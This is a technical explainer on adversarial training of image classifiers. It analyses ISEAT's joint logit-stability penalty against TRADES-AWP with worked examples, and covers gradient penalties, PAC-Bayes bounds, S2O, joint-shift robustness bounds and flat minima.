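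Li and Spratling use this squared version in their experiments so that the choice of distance does not affect the comparison. They argue that TRADES-AWP does not make full use of the weight shift, because its comparison term does not explicitly limit how far the shift itself moves the logits. They make this argument in words; the expansion and numerical example below, which illustrate the difference, are not from their paper.

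Let J_x be the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the pixel values, and J_θ the matrix of slopes with respect to the weights, both taken at the clean image and unshifted weights. For small shifts,

f(x+δ; θ+v) − f(x; θ) ≈ J_x δ + J_θ v + M(δ, v).

Here J_x δ is the effect of the attack alone and J_θ v is the effect of the weight shift alone. The mixed term M(δ, v) is the change the weight shift makes to the network's response to the attack. The approximation leaves out the curvature in δ alone and in v alone.

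In TRADES-AWP, J_θ v appears in the logits of both images, so it cancels when one set is subtracted from the other. Any change that v makes to the clean logits cancels in the same way, even if it is too large or nonlinear for the approximation to hold. If the attack had no effect on an image, the TRADES-AWP term would be zero even if the weight shift moved the logits far.

This can be worked out by hand for a network with two inputs, two classes and a single layer, f = Wx, where W is the identity matrix. The clean input is x = (1, 0.5), so the logits are also (1, 0.5), and the true class is the first. With a budget of 0.1 per input, the attack that raises the cross-entropy most is δ = (−0.1, 0.1). The example uses the weight shift v = diag(−0.05, 0.05), which lowers the first logit and raises the second.

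| Input | Logits at W | Logits at W + v |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.525) |
| Attacked | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.855, 0.63) |

The three penalties compare different pairs of cells from this table:

| Penalty | Difference in logits | Terms included | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only | (−0.1, 0.1) | J_x δ | 0.0200 |
| TRADES-AWP, squared version | (−0.095, 0.105) | J_x δ + M | 0.02005 |
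| Joint | (−0.145, 0.13) | J_x δ + J_θ v + M | 0.0379 |

The weight shift barely changes the TRADES-AWP penalty but nearly doubles the joint one. Doubling v raises the joint penalty to 0.0617 and the TRADES-AWP penalty to 0.0202. A diagonal v keeps the arithmetic short, but AWP's formula would change all four entries of W. For a shift of the same overall size, AWP's formula gives a joint penalty of 0.0475 and a TRADES-AWP penalty of 0.0194, which is slightly below the input-only value.

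Li and Spratling say that the joint comparison can in theory regularise more strongly than TRADES-AWP. Whether it does so for a given image depends on the directions of the two shifts. Let a be the logit difference in TRADES-AWP and b the change that the weight shift makes to the clean logits. The joint penalty is then

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + 2a·b + ‖b‖².

In the example, these three parts are 0.02005, 0.01475 and 0.003125. Most of the increase comes from the middle part, which is positive because the attack and the weight shift move the logits in the same direction. If v had the opposite sign, the TRADES-AWP penalty would still be 0.02005, but the joint penalty would fall to 0.0079. This can happen in training because v raises the average loss of the batch but may lower the loss of some images in it. For those images, the weight shift partly offsets the attack and reduces the penalty.

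The example also uses an unusually large weight shift, with a relative size of 0.05, while Li and Spratling use values of γ between 0.005 and 0.009. With a diagonal shift of relative size 0.005, the joint penalty in the example would be 0.0215, about 8% above the input-only value. Shifts can compound across the many layers of a deep network, so the example shows which effects each penalty includes but not how large they are in practice.

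### The shifts raise cross-entropy, not logit distance

PGD finds δ by raising the cross-entropy at the unshifted weights, and AWP then finds v by raising the average cross-entropy on the resulting images. The penalty measures how far these two shifts move the logits, although neither shift is chosen to maximise that distance.

TRADES matches the attack to the penalty more closely. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes the usual implementation, in which ten-step PGD raises the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions instead of the cross-entropy. PGD also raises the divergence in the original TRADES-AWP, which Wu and colleagues describe in an appendix to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. The weight shift then raises the whole TRADES loss, the clean cross-entropy plus β times the divergence.

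A cross-entropy attack does not always find the perturbation that moves the logits furthest. If W in the small example instead has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the weights are not shifted, the attack that most raises the cross-entropy is still (−0.1, 0.1). It moves the logits by (−0.1, 0.1), a squared distance of 0.02. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1) moves them by (0.3, 0.3), a squared distance of 0.18, but maximising cross-entropy does not favour it because it raises both logits equally and so leaves the loss and the prediction unchanged.

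A low joint penalty therefore means that the logits move little under the shifts that training found, which were chosen to cause misclassification. Other permitted shifts may still move them more. Focusing on misclassification is arguably right for a classifier, since adding the same amount to every logit does not change the predicted class. It also saves computation, because a single PGD run provides the attacked images for both the cross-entropy and the penalty, whereas a separate search for the largest logit distance would need more passes through the network.

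### One training step

Li and Spratling train on batches of 128 images. With the standard settings, each batch goes through the following steps:

1. Find δᵢ for each image with PGD at the weights θ.
2. Find v for the batch with AWP's single step.
3. Run the clean images at θ and keep their logits and losses.
4. Run the attacked images at θ + v and keep theirs.
5. Rank the images by the difference between the two losses, and set the weights wᵢ from the ranking.
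6. Add up the cross-entropy and the weighted penalties, and compute the gradient of the total.
7. Remove v and update θ with that gradient.

Step 6 needs special handling. A network's gradient normally comes from one backward pass, which traces the loss back through the computations that produced it. Here the loss depends on the same network at two settings of its weights. Standard software keeps one copy of the weights, and adding v to it overwrites the values needed to trace f(x; θ) backwards. Li and Spratling therefore treat the loss as a function of two networks, one with weights θ′ = θ + v and one with weights θ, and add up a gradient from each:

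∂L/∂θ = G_shifted + G_clean.

G_shifted comes from backpropagating through the shifted network with the clean logits held fixed, and G_clean comes from backpropagating through the unshifted network with the attacked logits held fixed. Adding the two gradients is correct if v is treated as a constant during the update, as in AWP, because any change to θ then changes θ′ by the same amount.

The pass through the unshifted network can change the direction of training. In the original example, the top-left entry of W links the first input to the first logit. The joint penalty's gradient for this entry is −0.261 from the shifted pass and +0.290 from the unshifted pass, a total of +0.029. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so the shifted pass alone would raise this weight and lift the attacked logit from 0.855 towards the clean value of 1. Both passes together lower the weight slightly,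 because raising it would lift the clean logit as well. Across all four entries, the combined gradient makes the layer respond less to the attack, whereas the gradient from the shifted pass alone would move the attacked logits towards the clean ones as if the clean ones were fixed.

In the single layer, training cannot reduce the effect of a fixed weight shift v on the clean logits, because that effect is vx, which does not depend on W. In a network with several layers, the effect of shifting one layer depends on the weights of the others, so training can reduce it.

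### Squared distance or KL divergence

The gradients of the two measures explain much of the difference between them. With respect to the attacked logits z′, the squared distance from the clean logits z has the gradient 2(z′ − z), while the divergence used in TRADES has the gradient p′ − p, the difference between the attacked and clean probabilities. For the cat photograph in the first table of logits, these are:

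| Measure | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared logit distance | −1.60 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| KL divergence | −0.32 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

No entry in the divergence's gradient can exceed 1 in size, and all of them approach zero when both predictions are confident in the same class. In the earlier example, where an attack cuts the cat logit from 20 to 10, the gradient for that logit is −20 with squared distance and about −0.0001 with the divergence. Squared distance therefore still affects training on images that the network already classifies confidently.

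This sensitivity has a drawback: as with adversarial logit pairing, training can reduce the joint term simply by shrinking the logits.

Li and Spratling say they chose squared distance because it performed better in their experiments, but its robust accuracy was only 0.12 points higher than the divergence's, which is less than the variation between runs. They list no separate λ for the divergence version. The two measures have very different scales, so a λ that suits one may not suit the other.

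In other studies, which used related but not identical penalties, squared error mostly worked better than the divergence. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) replaced the divergence with squared error in both plain adversarial training and TRADES. This improved clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or both, without extra computation. Unsquared distances worked poorly in the same study. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) reports that mean squared error regularised more strongly than the divergence and was more effective against robust overfitting.

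*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) found that adding a least-squares penalty to plain adversarial training worked about as well as TRADES, or slightly better. The clearest counterexample is *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which compared squared distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a symmetric version of the KL divergence within its own training method, and got the best overall results with the symmetric KL divergence. The paper tried a different range of penalty strengths for each measure, which a fair comparison requires.

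These results make squared distance a reasonable choice, but they do not show that it is essential to the joint term. The term could instead use the divergence to compare the predicted probabilities for the attacked image at θ + v with those for the clean image at θ, which would still include the effect of the weight shift.

### Logit penalties and gradient penalties

A gradient penalty is another way to flatten the input loss landscape. It measures how steeply the loss, or one class's output, changes with the pixel values of the clean image, and adds the size of that gradient to the training loss. Li and Spratling give two reasons for penalising logits instead.

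Penalising the input gradient requires a backward pass to compute that gradient, and training must then differentiate it with respect to the weights. This double backpropagation takes a lot of computation. A logit penalty compares two outputs of the network, so it needs only ordinary gradients.

The other reason is performance. Li and Spratling cite their earlier experiments in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (2022) as evidence that logit penalties improve robustness more than gradient penalties do, with a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues had likewise written in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* that methods which penalise gradients, curvature or departures from local linearity train quickly but only match the robustness of plain adversarial training. The claim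 that they train quickly seems to conflict with Li and Spratling's point about computation. Wu and colleagues were probably comparing gradient penalties with a full PGD attack, whereas Li and Spratling already run that attack and are comparing how much computation each penalty adds to it.

To first order, the input-only logit penalty is ‖J_x δ‖², which measures how all K logits respond to one harmful perturbation. The full penalty compares the logits before and after the perturbation, so it also captures curvature that the gradient at the clean image misses. A gradient penalty, by contrast, covers every direction around the clean image, but only at that point and usually for one output. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) criticises penalising a single class's gradient because this encourages the network to use input features consistently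 for the labelled class but does not account for how the same features affect other classes. The resulting robustness can therefore be spurious and hold only under specific conditions.

### Hyper-parameters

ISEAT has two settings to tune. The strength of the penalty, λ, affects only the penalty. The size of the weight shift, γ, affects both parts of the loss, because a larger v raises the cross-entropy and usually also increases the distance between the logits. Li and Spratling chose both by grid search, which tries combinations of values and keeps the best:

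| Training data | Network | λ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10 with IDBH | WideResNet-34-10 and 28-10 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| TinyImageNet | PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

IDBH is a data augmentation method that Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training. The extra images have no human labels, so another classifier labelled them. The values of γ are close to those Wu and colleagues found useful, which were between 0.001 and 0.005 for both plain adversarial training and TRADES, and up to 0.01 for plain adversarial training alone.

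The best λ is less consistent. It is 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and the ten-class datasets, but 0.01 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for CIFAR-10 when training includes extra images. The number of classes does not explain this pattern, although more classes could call for a smaller λ because the squared distance adds up the changes in all K logits. Anyone applying the method to a new dataset would probably need to search for λ again.

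On most datasets, the penalty also starts only partway through training. Li and Spratling found that smoothing both landscapes at a learning rate of 0.1 lowered clean and robust accuracy, which they attribute to over-regularisation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they therefore keep λ at zero, which leaves ordinary AWP, until the learning rate first drops, from 0.1 to 0.01. This happens after epoch 100 of the standard 200-epoch schedule.

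On these datasets the joint term thus applies only in the second half of training. It is most needed then, because Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, training starts at a learning rate of 0.01, so the penalty applies from the first epoch. Li and Spratling instead stabilise the start of that run by raising the attack's budget from 0 to 8/255 over the first five epochs.

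### Running cost

Li and Spratling timed the training of WideResNet-34-10 on a single graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3080 Ti:

| Training method | Seconds per batch | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.253 | – |
| With the weighted input-only term | 0.268 | 6% |
| With AWP | 0.277 | 9% |
| ISEAT | 0.298 | 18% |

Counting passes through the network roughly reproduces these figures. Plain adversarial training needs eleven forward-backward passes per batch, ten for PGD and one for the weight update. AWP adds one more to find v, an increase of 9%. ISEAT adds that pass and another for the clean images at the unshifted weights, an increase of 18% over plain adversarial training.

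The input-only term adds less overhead than a full extra pass would, possibly because the clean and attacked images use the same weights and can go through the network together. In ISEAT, the clean and attacked images need different weights, so the combined method adds more overhead than the 15% that its two components add separately.

Li and Spratling consider the added training time acceptable, and compare it with increases of 40% for LAS-AT, which trains a second network to choose the attack settings for each image, and 77% for PART, which reweights pixels. But ISEAT's percentage increase depends on the number of steps in the PGD attack. With a one-step attack, plain adversarial training would need only two passes per batch, so ISEAT's two extra passes would roughly double the training time.

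## Why should stable logits make a classifier more robust?

ISEAT's extra computation is worthwhile only if smaller changes in the logits lead to fewer errors under attack. For a single image, two standard calculations establish this link for any classifier that predicts the class with the highest logit.

### From logit change to label and loss

Let m be the lead of the top logit over the runner-up (in earlier formulas m counted the images in a batch), and let Δ be the vector of changes that an attack makes to the logits. The label can change only if some rival gains at least m on the top class. The difference between two entries of a vector is at most √2 times the vector's length, so a change with

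‖Δ‖ < m/√2

cannot alter the label. With a lead of 1.5, the limit is about 1.06. An attacker reaches it most efficiently by lowering the top logit by 0.75 and raising the runner-up by 0.75. In the first table of logits, "cat" leads by 1.0, so the limit is 0.71. The attack moves the logits by 1.00 and the label changes.

A change above the limit is not always harmful, since a shift common to all the logits never changes the label.

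The cross-entropy loss has a similar bound. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p is the vector of probabilities and e_y has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The length of this gradient never exceeds √2, so the loss changes by at most √2‖Δ‖. For the cat photograph, the bound is 1.41 and the loss rises by 0.61.

The penalty is based on the squared logit distance averaged over images. If this average is P, the two shifts raise the average loss by at most √(2P), so P = 0.02 limits the rise to 0.2. With the joint term, this is the rise from the clean loss at the trained weights to the attacked loss at the shifted weights.

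These bounds limit only how much worse a network gets under attack. A network that gives every image the same logits has a penalty of zero and 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes. Stable logits are useful only if the clean predictions are mostly right, so the penalty must be combined with a classification loss.

### From one attacked point to the whole region

Both calculations apply only to the perturbation that produced Δ. A guarantee against every permitted attack needs a limit on the logit change throughout the region around the image, but training penalises the change at only one PGD point per training image.

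If the logits have Lipschitz constant l, they never move by more than l times the length of the input change. The label then stays the same for every input change of Euclidean length up to m/(√2·l). Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, prove a similar certificate that needs l to hold only within some radius of the image. Their certificate has 2 in place of √2, so the certified region is slightly smaller than necessary when we measure the logit change by Euclidean length.

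Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A lead of 1.5 is then certain to survive only if l is at most 0.61. Suppose PGD finds a perturbation of that length that moves the logits by 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 1.74 shows that l is at least 0.29, but l could still be 2 in a direction that PGD did not try. The attack therefore can't provide the upper bound on l that the certificate needs.

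A low penalty is therefore evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that separate PGD runs reach similar losses, which makes the evidence more credible. It would be worthless if the model's gradients were masked.

Keeping the output constant is also not always right. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives the example of a bird photograph with images of deer close to it. A network that assigned the label "bird" throughout a large region around the photograph would misclassify those deer. The paper therefore uses a separate perturbation radius for each training image. Logit stability likewise helps where the true class is constant across the region, but can reduce clean accuracy elsewhere.

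### Why shift weights that no attacker touches?

A network can be stable around its training images but unstable around test images. The main theoretical argument for perturbing the weights concerns this difference. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error that classifiers with random noise in their weights make on new data.

The theory compares a prior over weights, fixed before training, with a posterior centred on the trained weights θ. The KL divergence between them measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior, relative to the noise. A network that still works when a lot of noise is added to its weights does not depend on their exact values, so it is less likely to have memorised its training images.

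Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, build on a 2018 lemma by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. Choose a margin τ and add random noise to the weights. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every logit by less than τ/4 on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of N training images,

test error ≤ (share of training images with a lead of at most τ) + 4√[(KL + ln(6N/α))/(N − 1)].

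The share also includes misclassified images, since their true class has a negative lead. If the noise on each weight is independent with standard deviation s, and the prior has the same spread around zero, the KL term equals ‖θ‖²/(2s²), so a network that tolerates twice as much noise has a quarter of the KL term.

A later version by Xiao, Sun and Luo covers attacks. It replaces the clean lead with the lead under the worst permitted attack. It also requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes this lead by no more than τ/2. The resulting bound applies to robust error on new images. Like the joint stability term, its condition involves attacked inputs and altered weights together.

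The lemma only partly matches what ISEAT does. It concerns random noise and every possible input, while ISEAT uses one deliberately harmful weight shift per batch and only training images. A harmful shift is a harder test than a random shift of the same length, but testing one shift found with a single gradient step does not show that every shift of that length is safe.

A rough calculation also shows that the KL term is far too large for the PAC-Bayes bound to be useful here. For a network with ten million weights and random noise about as long as an AWP shift with γ = 0.005, the KL term is 20,000 per weight, or 200 billion in total. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and α = 0.05, the bound drops below 100% error only when the KL term is under about 3,100. PAC-Bayes thus gives a reason to expect that stability under weight shifts will help on new images, but no useful estimate of how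 much.

### S2O: a penalty derived from a PAC-Bayes bound

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks treat the noise on each weight as independent. Jin and colleagues let the noise on different weights be correlated, and derive a bound on robust error that includes each layer's correlation matrix and is tighter when the correlations are weaker. Their theorem applies to fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and to attacks of limited Euclidean length.

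Their method, Second-Order Statistics Optimization (S²O), adds a penalty on these correlations to adversarial training. Computing the correlations exactly would take too much memory, so the method estimates them from the last layer's input activations on clean and attacked images. S²O does not penalise logit changes, but it is a test of whether a training target taken from this theory improves robustness in practice.

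Jin and colleagues varied the penalty's strength for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. These are the results in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Strength | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, training images | PGD-20, test images | Gap | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
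| 0.2 | 83.43 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

The gap between training and test robustness narrows as the theory predicts, up to a penalty strength of 0.3, but accuracy under AutoAttack is lower at that strength than with no penalty. A PAC-Bayes bound adds a complexity term to the training error, so reducing that term lowers the bound only if the training error doesn't rise by as much. The narrower gap in the lower rows comes partly from worse robustness on the training images.

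S²O also adds little to a method that already perturbs the weights. Adding it to TRADES with AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.4% on the 18-layer network. On WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 56.2% to 55.9%, although accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 1.45 points.

### Input shifts and weight shifts in a linear layer

Shifting the weights may also help more directly, because a linear layer multiplies weights by inputs and a shift in either one moves the output:

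(W + V)(x + δ) − Wx = Wδ + Vx + Vδ.

For any one image x, the weight shift V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² changes the logits exactly as a given attack δ does, because Vx = Wδ. In the small example with W equal to the identity matrix, x = (1, 0.5) and δ = (−0.1, 0.1), V has rows (−0.08, −0.04) and (0.08, 0.04). Both V and the attack move the logits by (−0.1, 0.1).

A standard calculation shows that the weight shift V is no larger, relative to the weights, than the input change δ is relative to the image x. So if the first layer is fully connected and an image's logits stay stable under every first-layer weight shift of up to 5%, they also stay stable under every input change of up to 5% of the image's length.

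AWP's shifts are too small to give this protection in full. For an image whose pixel values are all 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows a relative change of 6.3%, but Li and Spratling shift each layer by only 0.5% to 0.9%. The matching V also differs from image to image, while AWP uses one shift for the whole batch. Convolutional layers, which make up most of the networks in these experiments, apply the same weights at every position in the image, so they often cannot produce the required V.

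### Bounds for joint shifts

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, bound the combined effect of input and weight changes in networks with many layers. They assume fully connected layers and non-negative, non-decreasing activations with a slope of at most one, such as ReLU. Each input value may change by up to ε_x, and each weight by up to a limit set for its layer.

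The proof tracks the error from layer to layer. A shift in the input creates an error at the first layer, and each layer with perturbed weights adds an error proportional to the size of its inputs. Each later layer can multiply the accumulated error by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights. The theorem limits how much any rival class can gain on the predicted one at the output.

For a single layer with d inputs and a weight limit of ε_w, the gain of class i on class j is at most

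ε_x‖W_i − W_j‖₁ + 2ε_w(‖x‖₁ + d·ε_x),

where W_i is the row of weights for class i and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In the small example, with ε_x = 0.1 and ε_w = 0.05, this gives 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37. The true class leads by 0.5, so no permitted combination of shifts can change the label. The pair of shifts in the earlier worked example cuts the lead to 0.225, a loss of 0.275.

Unlike a PGD search, the formula covers every permitted shift. But it multiplies the row sums of successive layers, so its result can be far larger than the real effect in a deep network.

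Tsai and colleagues turned the bound into two penalties, one for input shifts and one for weight shifts, and tested them on MNIST with a four-layer network. Their attack changed the image and the weights together over 100 steps. Networks adversarially trained on inputs alone were still vulnerable to weight shifts, in some cases more so than ordinary networks. Training with both penalties gave higher overall accuracy across the range of joint attacks. But the study dealt with attackers who alter stored weights, for example by flipping bits in memory, so its results do not show that weight shifts in training help against attacks on images alone.

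In a second paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, the same researchers (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) treat weight shifts separately. They show that shifting each last-layer weight by up to ε changes the lead of one class over another by at most 2ε‖z‖₁, where z is the input to that layer. They consider the worst weight shift for each image and contrast this with AWP, which finds its shift only after attacking the images. Bounding the worst shift for each image is the stronger requirement, because AWP uses a single shift for the whole batch, which may harm some images and help others.

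Many neurons in a ReLU network output zero for a given image, and Muthukumar and Sulam use this to obtain tighter bounds. If a neuron's input is far below zero, small shifts cannot activate it. Near that image, the network behaves like a smaller one without those neurons, and the smaller network usually amplifies errors less.

For a joint shift, the question is how far the weights can move before one of these neurons might activate on an attacked image. Let ν be the greatest Euclidean length of the attack, with images scaled to a length of at most one. Let c_k, between 0 and 1, measure how firmly inactive the chosen neurons in layer k are. The permitted weight change is then

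r = min over k of max(0, c_k − ν) / (k(1 + ν)).

With three layers, c_k = 0.5 in each and ν = 0.1, r is 0.12. A stronger attack with ν = 0.3 reduces r to 0.05, and at ν = 0.5 r is zero. Input and weight shifts count against the same limit, so a network that must withstand stronger attacks can tolerate less movement in its weights.

Within this radius, the theorem bounds the distance between f(x+δ; θ+v) and f(x+δ; θ). Adding the change in logits that the attack causes at the unshifted weights θ gives a bound on the joint stability term.

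Muthukumar and Sulam use the result to bound robust error on new images. They assume fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, limits on the weights, and a second set of unlabelled images as large as the training set. They acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous when a network has many more weights than training images, as all the large image classifiers discussed here do.

### What if training only shrinks the logits?

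As with logit pairing, training can lower the penalty by shrinking the logits, without making the classifier more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 0.1 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100, but it cuts the logit change, the lead m and the limit m/√2 by the same factor of 10. No label changes, because what matters for the label is the logit change relative to the lead, and that stays the same. For the cat photograph, a change of 1.00 against a limit of 0.71 becomes a change of 0.100 against a limit of 0.071.

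Kanai and colleagues inferred that scaling the logits alone does not improve robustness, because their tanh networks failed even though the final logits were small. Large logits did accompany poor robustness in their CIFAR-10 networks, which, without adversarial training, had almost no robust accuracy once the average length of the logit vector exceeded about seven.

In ISEAT, the cross-entropy on attacked images works against the shrinkage. The next table shows the effect of scaling all the logits for two images, with λ = 0.1 and an image weight of 1. The attack fails on the first image, which has clean logits of (6, 0, 0) and attacked logits of (5, 1, 0), with the first class correct. It succeeds on the second image, the cat photograph.

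| Scale | Attack fails: cross-entropy | Attack fails: total loss | Attack succeeds: cross-entropy | Attack succeeds: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.957 | 1.057 |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.183 | 0.933 | 0.989 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.247 | 0.938 | 0.963 |
| 0.1 | 0.823 | 0.825 | 1.045 | 1.046 |

When the attack fails, shrinking the logits to three quarters of their size lowers the total loss, but shrinking them to a tenth nearly quadruples it. Cross-entropy does little to prevent shrinking when the attack succeeds. In that case the total loss is lowest with the logits at about half their size, and even at a tenth it is slightly lower than at full size.

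With two classes, the trade-off can be written in one line. Let a be the lead of the true class under attack, P the squared logit distance and c the scale. The loss is

log(1 + e^(−ca)) + λc²P.

Substituting u for the scaled lead ca turns this into log(1 + e^(−u)) + λu²P/a². If a is positive and the scale c can vary freely during training, the lowest achievable loss depends only on λ and P/a², the squared logit change divided by the squared lead. For a = 3, P = 2 and λ = 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.213, at a scale of about 0.74. Halving the logit change while keeping the lead the same reduces the lowest loss to 0.097 and raises the best scale to about 1.09.

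The main reply to the objection is that shrinking the logits lowers the loss only by a limited amount. After that, training can lower it further only by reducing the change relative to the lead, which does improve stability at the attacked point.

The reply fails for images that the network misclassifies under attack. With two classes, a is then negative, and both parts of the loss fall as the logits shrink. When early stopping would halt plain adversarial training, the network misclassifies about 40% of training images under attack, and ISEAT switches on its penalty at around the same stage. All images share one network, so the overall scale of the logits is a compromise between images whose loss falls with larger logits and images whose loss falls with smaller ones. Some shrinkage is likely. Summers and Dinneen found that adversarial logit pairing halved the variance of the logits.

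Part of the penalty's effect goes into shrinking the logits this way, but that should not produce a false gain under AutoAttack, because its attack based on ratios of logits does not depend on their scale. Comparing P/a² between networks trained with and without the joint term, using only images that both classify correctly under attack, could show how much of the penalty's fall reflects real stability.

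## How does logit stability relate to flat minima?

ISEAT takes its weight shift from AWP, which aims for a flat minimum, a set of weights around which the loss stays low. The usual argument for flat minima is that test images give a slightly different loss surface from training images, so the lowest points of the two surfaces do not coincide. This offset can leave the test loss high around a sharp minimum but matters little around a flat one.

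If a network's logits barely change when its weights shift, its loss barely changes either, so logit stability implies a kind of flatness. A flat loss doesn't imply stable logits, because a network can also flatten its loss by becoming very confident, whether or not it is right.

### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, define two measures of flatness for adversarial training. Both start from the rise in the loss under attack when the weights shift by v:

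R(v) = max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ + v) − max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ).

Average-case flatness is the mean of R(v) over random shifts, and worst-case flatness is the largest R(v) found by attacking the weights. In both cases, a lower value means a flatter minimum. Stutz and colleagues compute new adversarial images for the shifted weights, whereas AWP reuses the ones computed for the original weights.

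Both measures limit each layer's shift to a fraction ξ of the size of that layer's weights, but they need very different values of ξ. The average-case measure uses ten random shifts with ξ = 0.5. The worst-case measure uses PGD on the image and the weights together and takes the worst of ten restarts. It sets ξ to 0.00075 because the loss rises very quickly in harmful directions. AWP's usual limit of 0.005 lies between these values.

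As in AWP, the limit is relative to the size of the weights, because different weights can produce the same classifier. For example, a network that outputs a·b·x computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. Adding 0.1 to b increases the output by 10% in the first version but doubles it in the second, so a measure based on absolute shifts would rate two identical classifiers differently. A 10% shift in either weight changes the output by 10% in both versions.

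Measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, often have this problem. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. Stutz and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 1,990 for their baseline network. Doubling the weights lowered it to 505 and halving them raised it to 7,936, although the network's robustness stayed the same. They also found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness across their models.

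Relative shifts do not solve every scaling problem. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies all the logits by 10, which changes the loss and its flatness but not the predicted classes.

### Logit movement limits part of the curvature

The chain rule splits the curvature of the loss into two parts. For one image and a weight shift v,

vᵀ(∇²L)v = (J_θ v)ᵀ H (J_θ v) + Σₖ (p − e_y)ₖ · vᵀ(∇²fₖ)v.

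The first part is the Gauss–Newton curvature. It combines J_θ v, the change in the logits, with H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the curvature of cross-entropy in the logits. The rest comes from the curvature of the logits as functions of the weights.

The Gauss–Newton part has a simple meaning. It is the variance of the K logit changes when each class counts in proportion to its predicted probability. A variance is never more than a quarter of the squared range, and the range of a vector's entries is at most √2 times its length, so

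(J_θ v)ᵀ H (J_θ v) ≤ ½‖J_θ v‖².

If the logits move little along v, the Gauss–Newton curvature along v is therefore also small. Suppose a weight shift changes the logits of the clean cat photograph by (−0.8, 0.6, 0), as the attack did in the first table of logits. The curvature can then be at most 0.5, and its actual value is 0.378. If the logits change in proportion to the shift, adding half of this curvature to the slope's contribution of 0.391 gives a predicted loss increase of 0.580, close to the true 0.608.

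The remainder contains the factor p − e_y, so it is close to zero when the network is confident and correct but can be large when the network is wrong. For misclassified images, a small logit change does not limit the full curvature, but it still limits the rise in loss, because the earlier bound of √2 times the logit change does not depend on curvature.

The converse fails because H is nearly zero for confident predictions. For example, if a cat photograph has logits (20, 0, 0) and a weight shift lowers the first logit to 10, the squared logit movement is 100, but the Gauss–Newton curvature is only about 0.0000004 and the loss stays below 0.0001. Shifting all the logits equally also gives zero curvature, however large the shift.

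ISEAT's joint penalty only indirectly limits J_θ v, the first-order effect of the weight shift v on the logits, because the attack's effect can partly cancel it and each batch supplies only one v. A low penalty is therefore evidence of flatness only in the harmful directions tried during training, and only on images where the two effects do not cancel.

### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

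Stutz and colleagues examined whether flatness correlates with robustness across many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained an 18-layer network for 150 epochs with each method, normally without early stopping, and tested on 1,000 images. They estimated the loss under attack with 20 steps of PGD from ten starting points, and robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

The table gives some of their results, with robust accuracy in per cent. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find wide, flat regions, and AutoAugment is a set of learned image transformations. SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU, and label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others.

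| Training | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0 | 46.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
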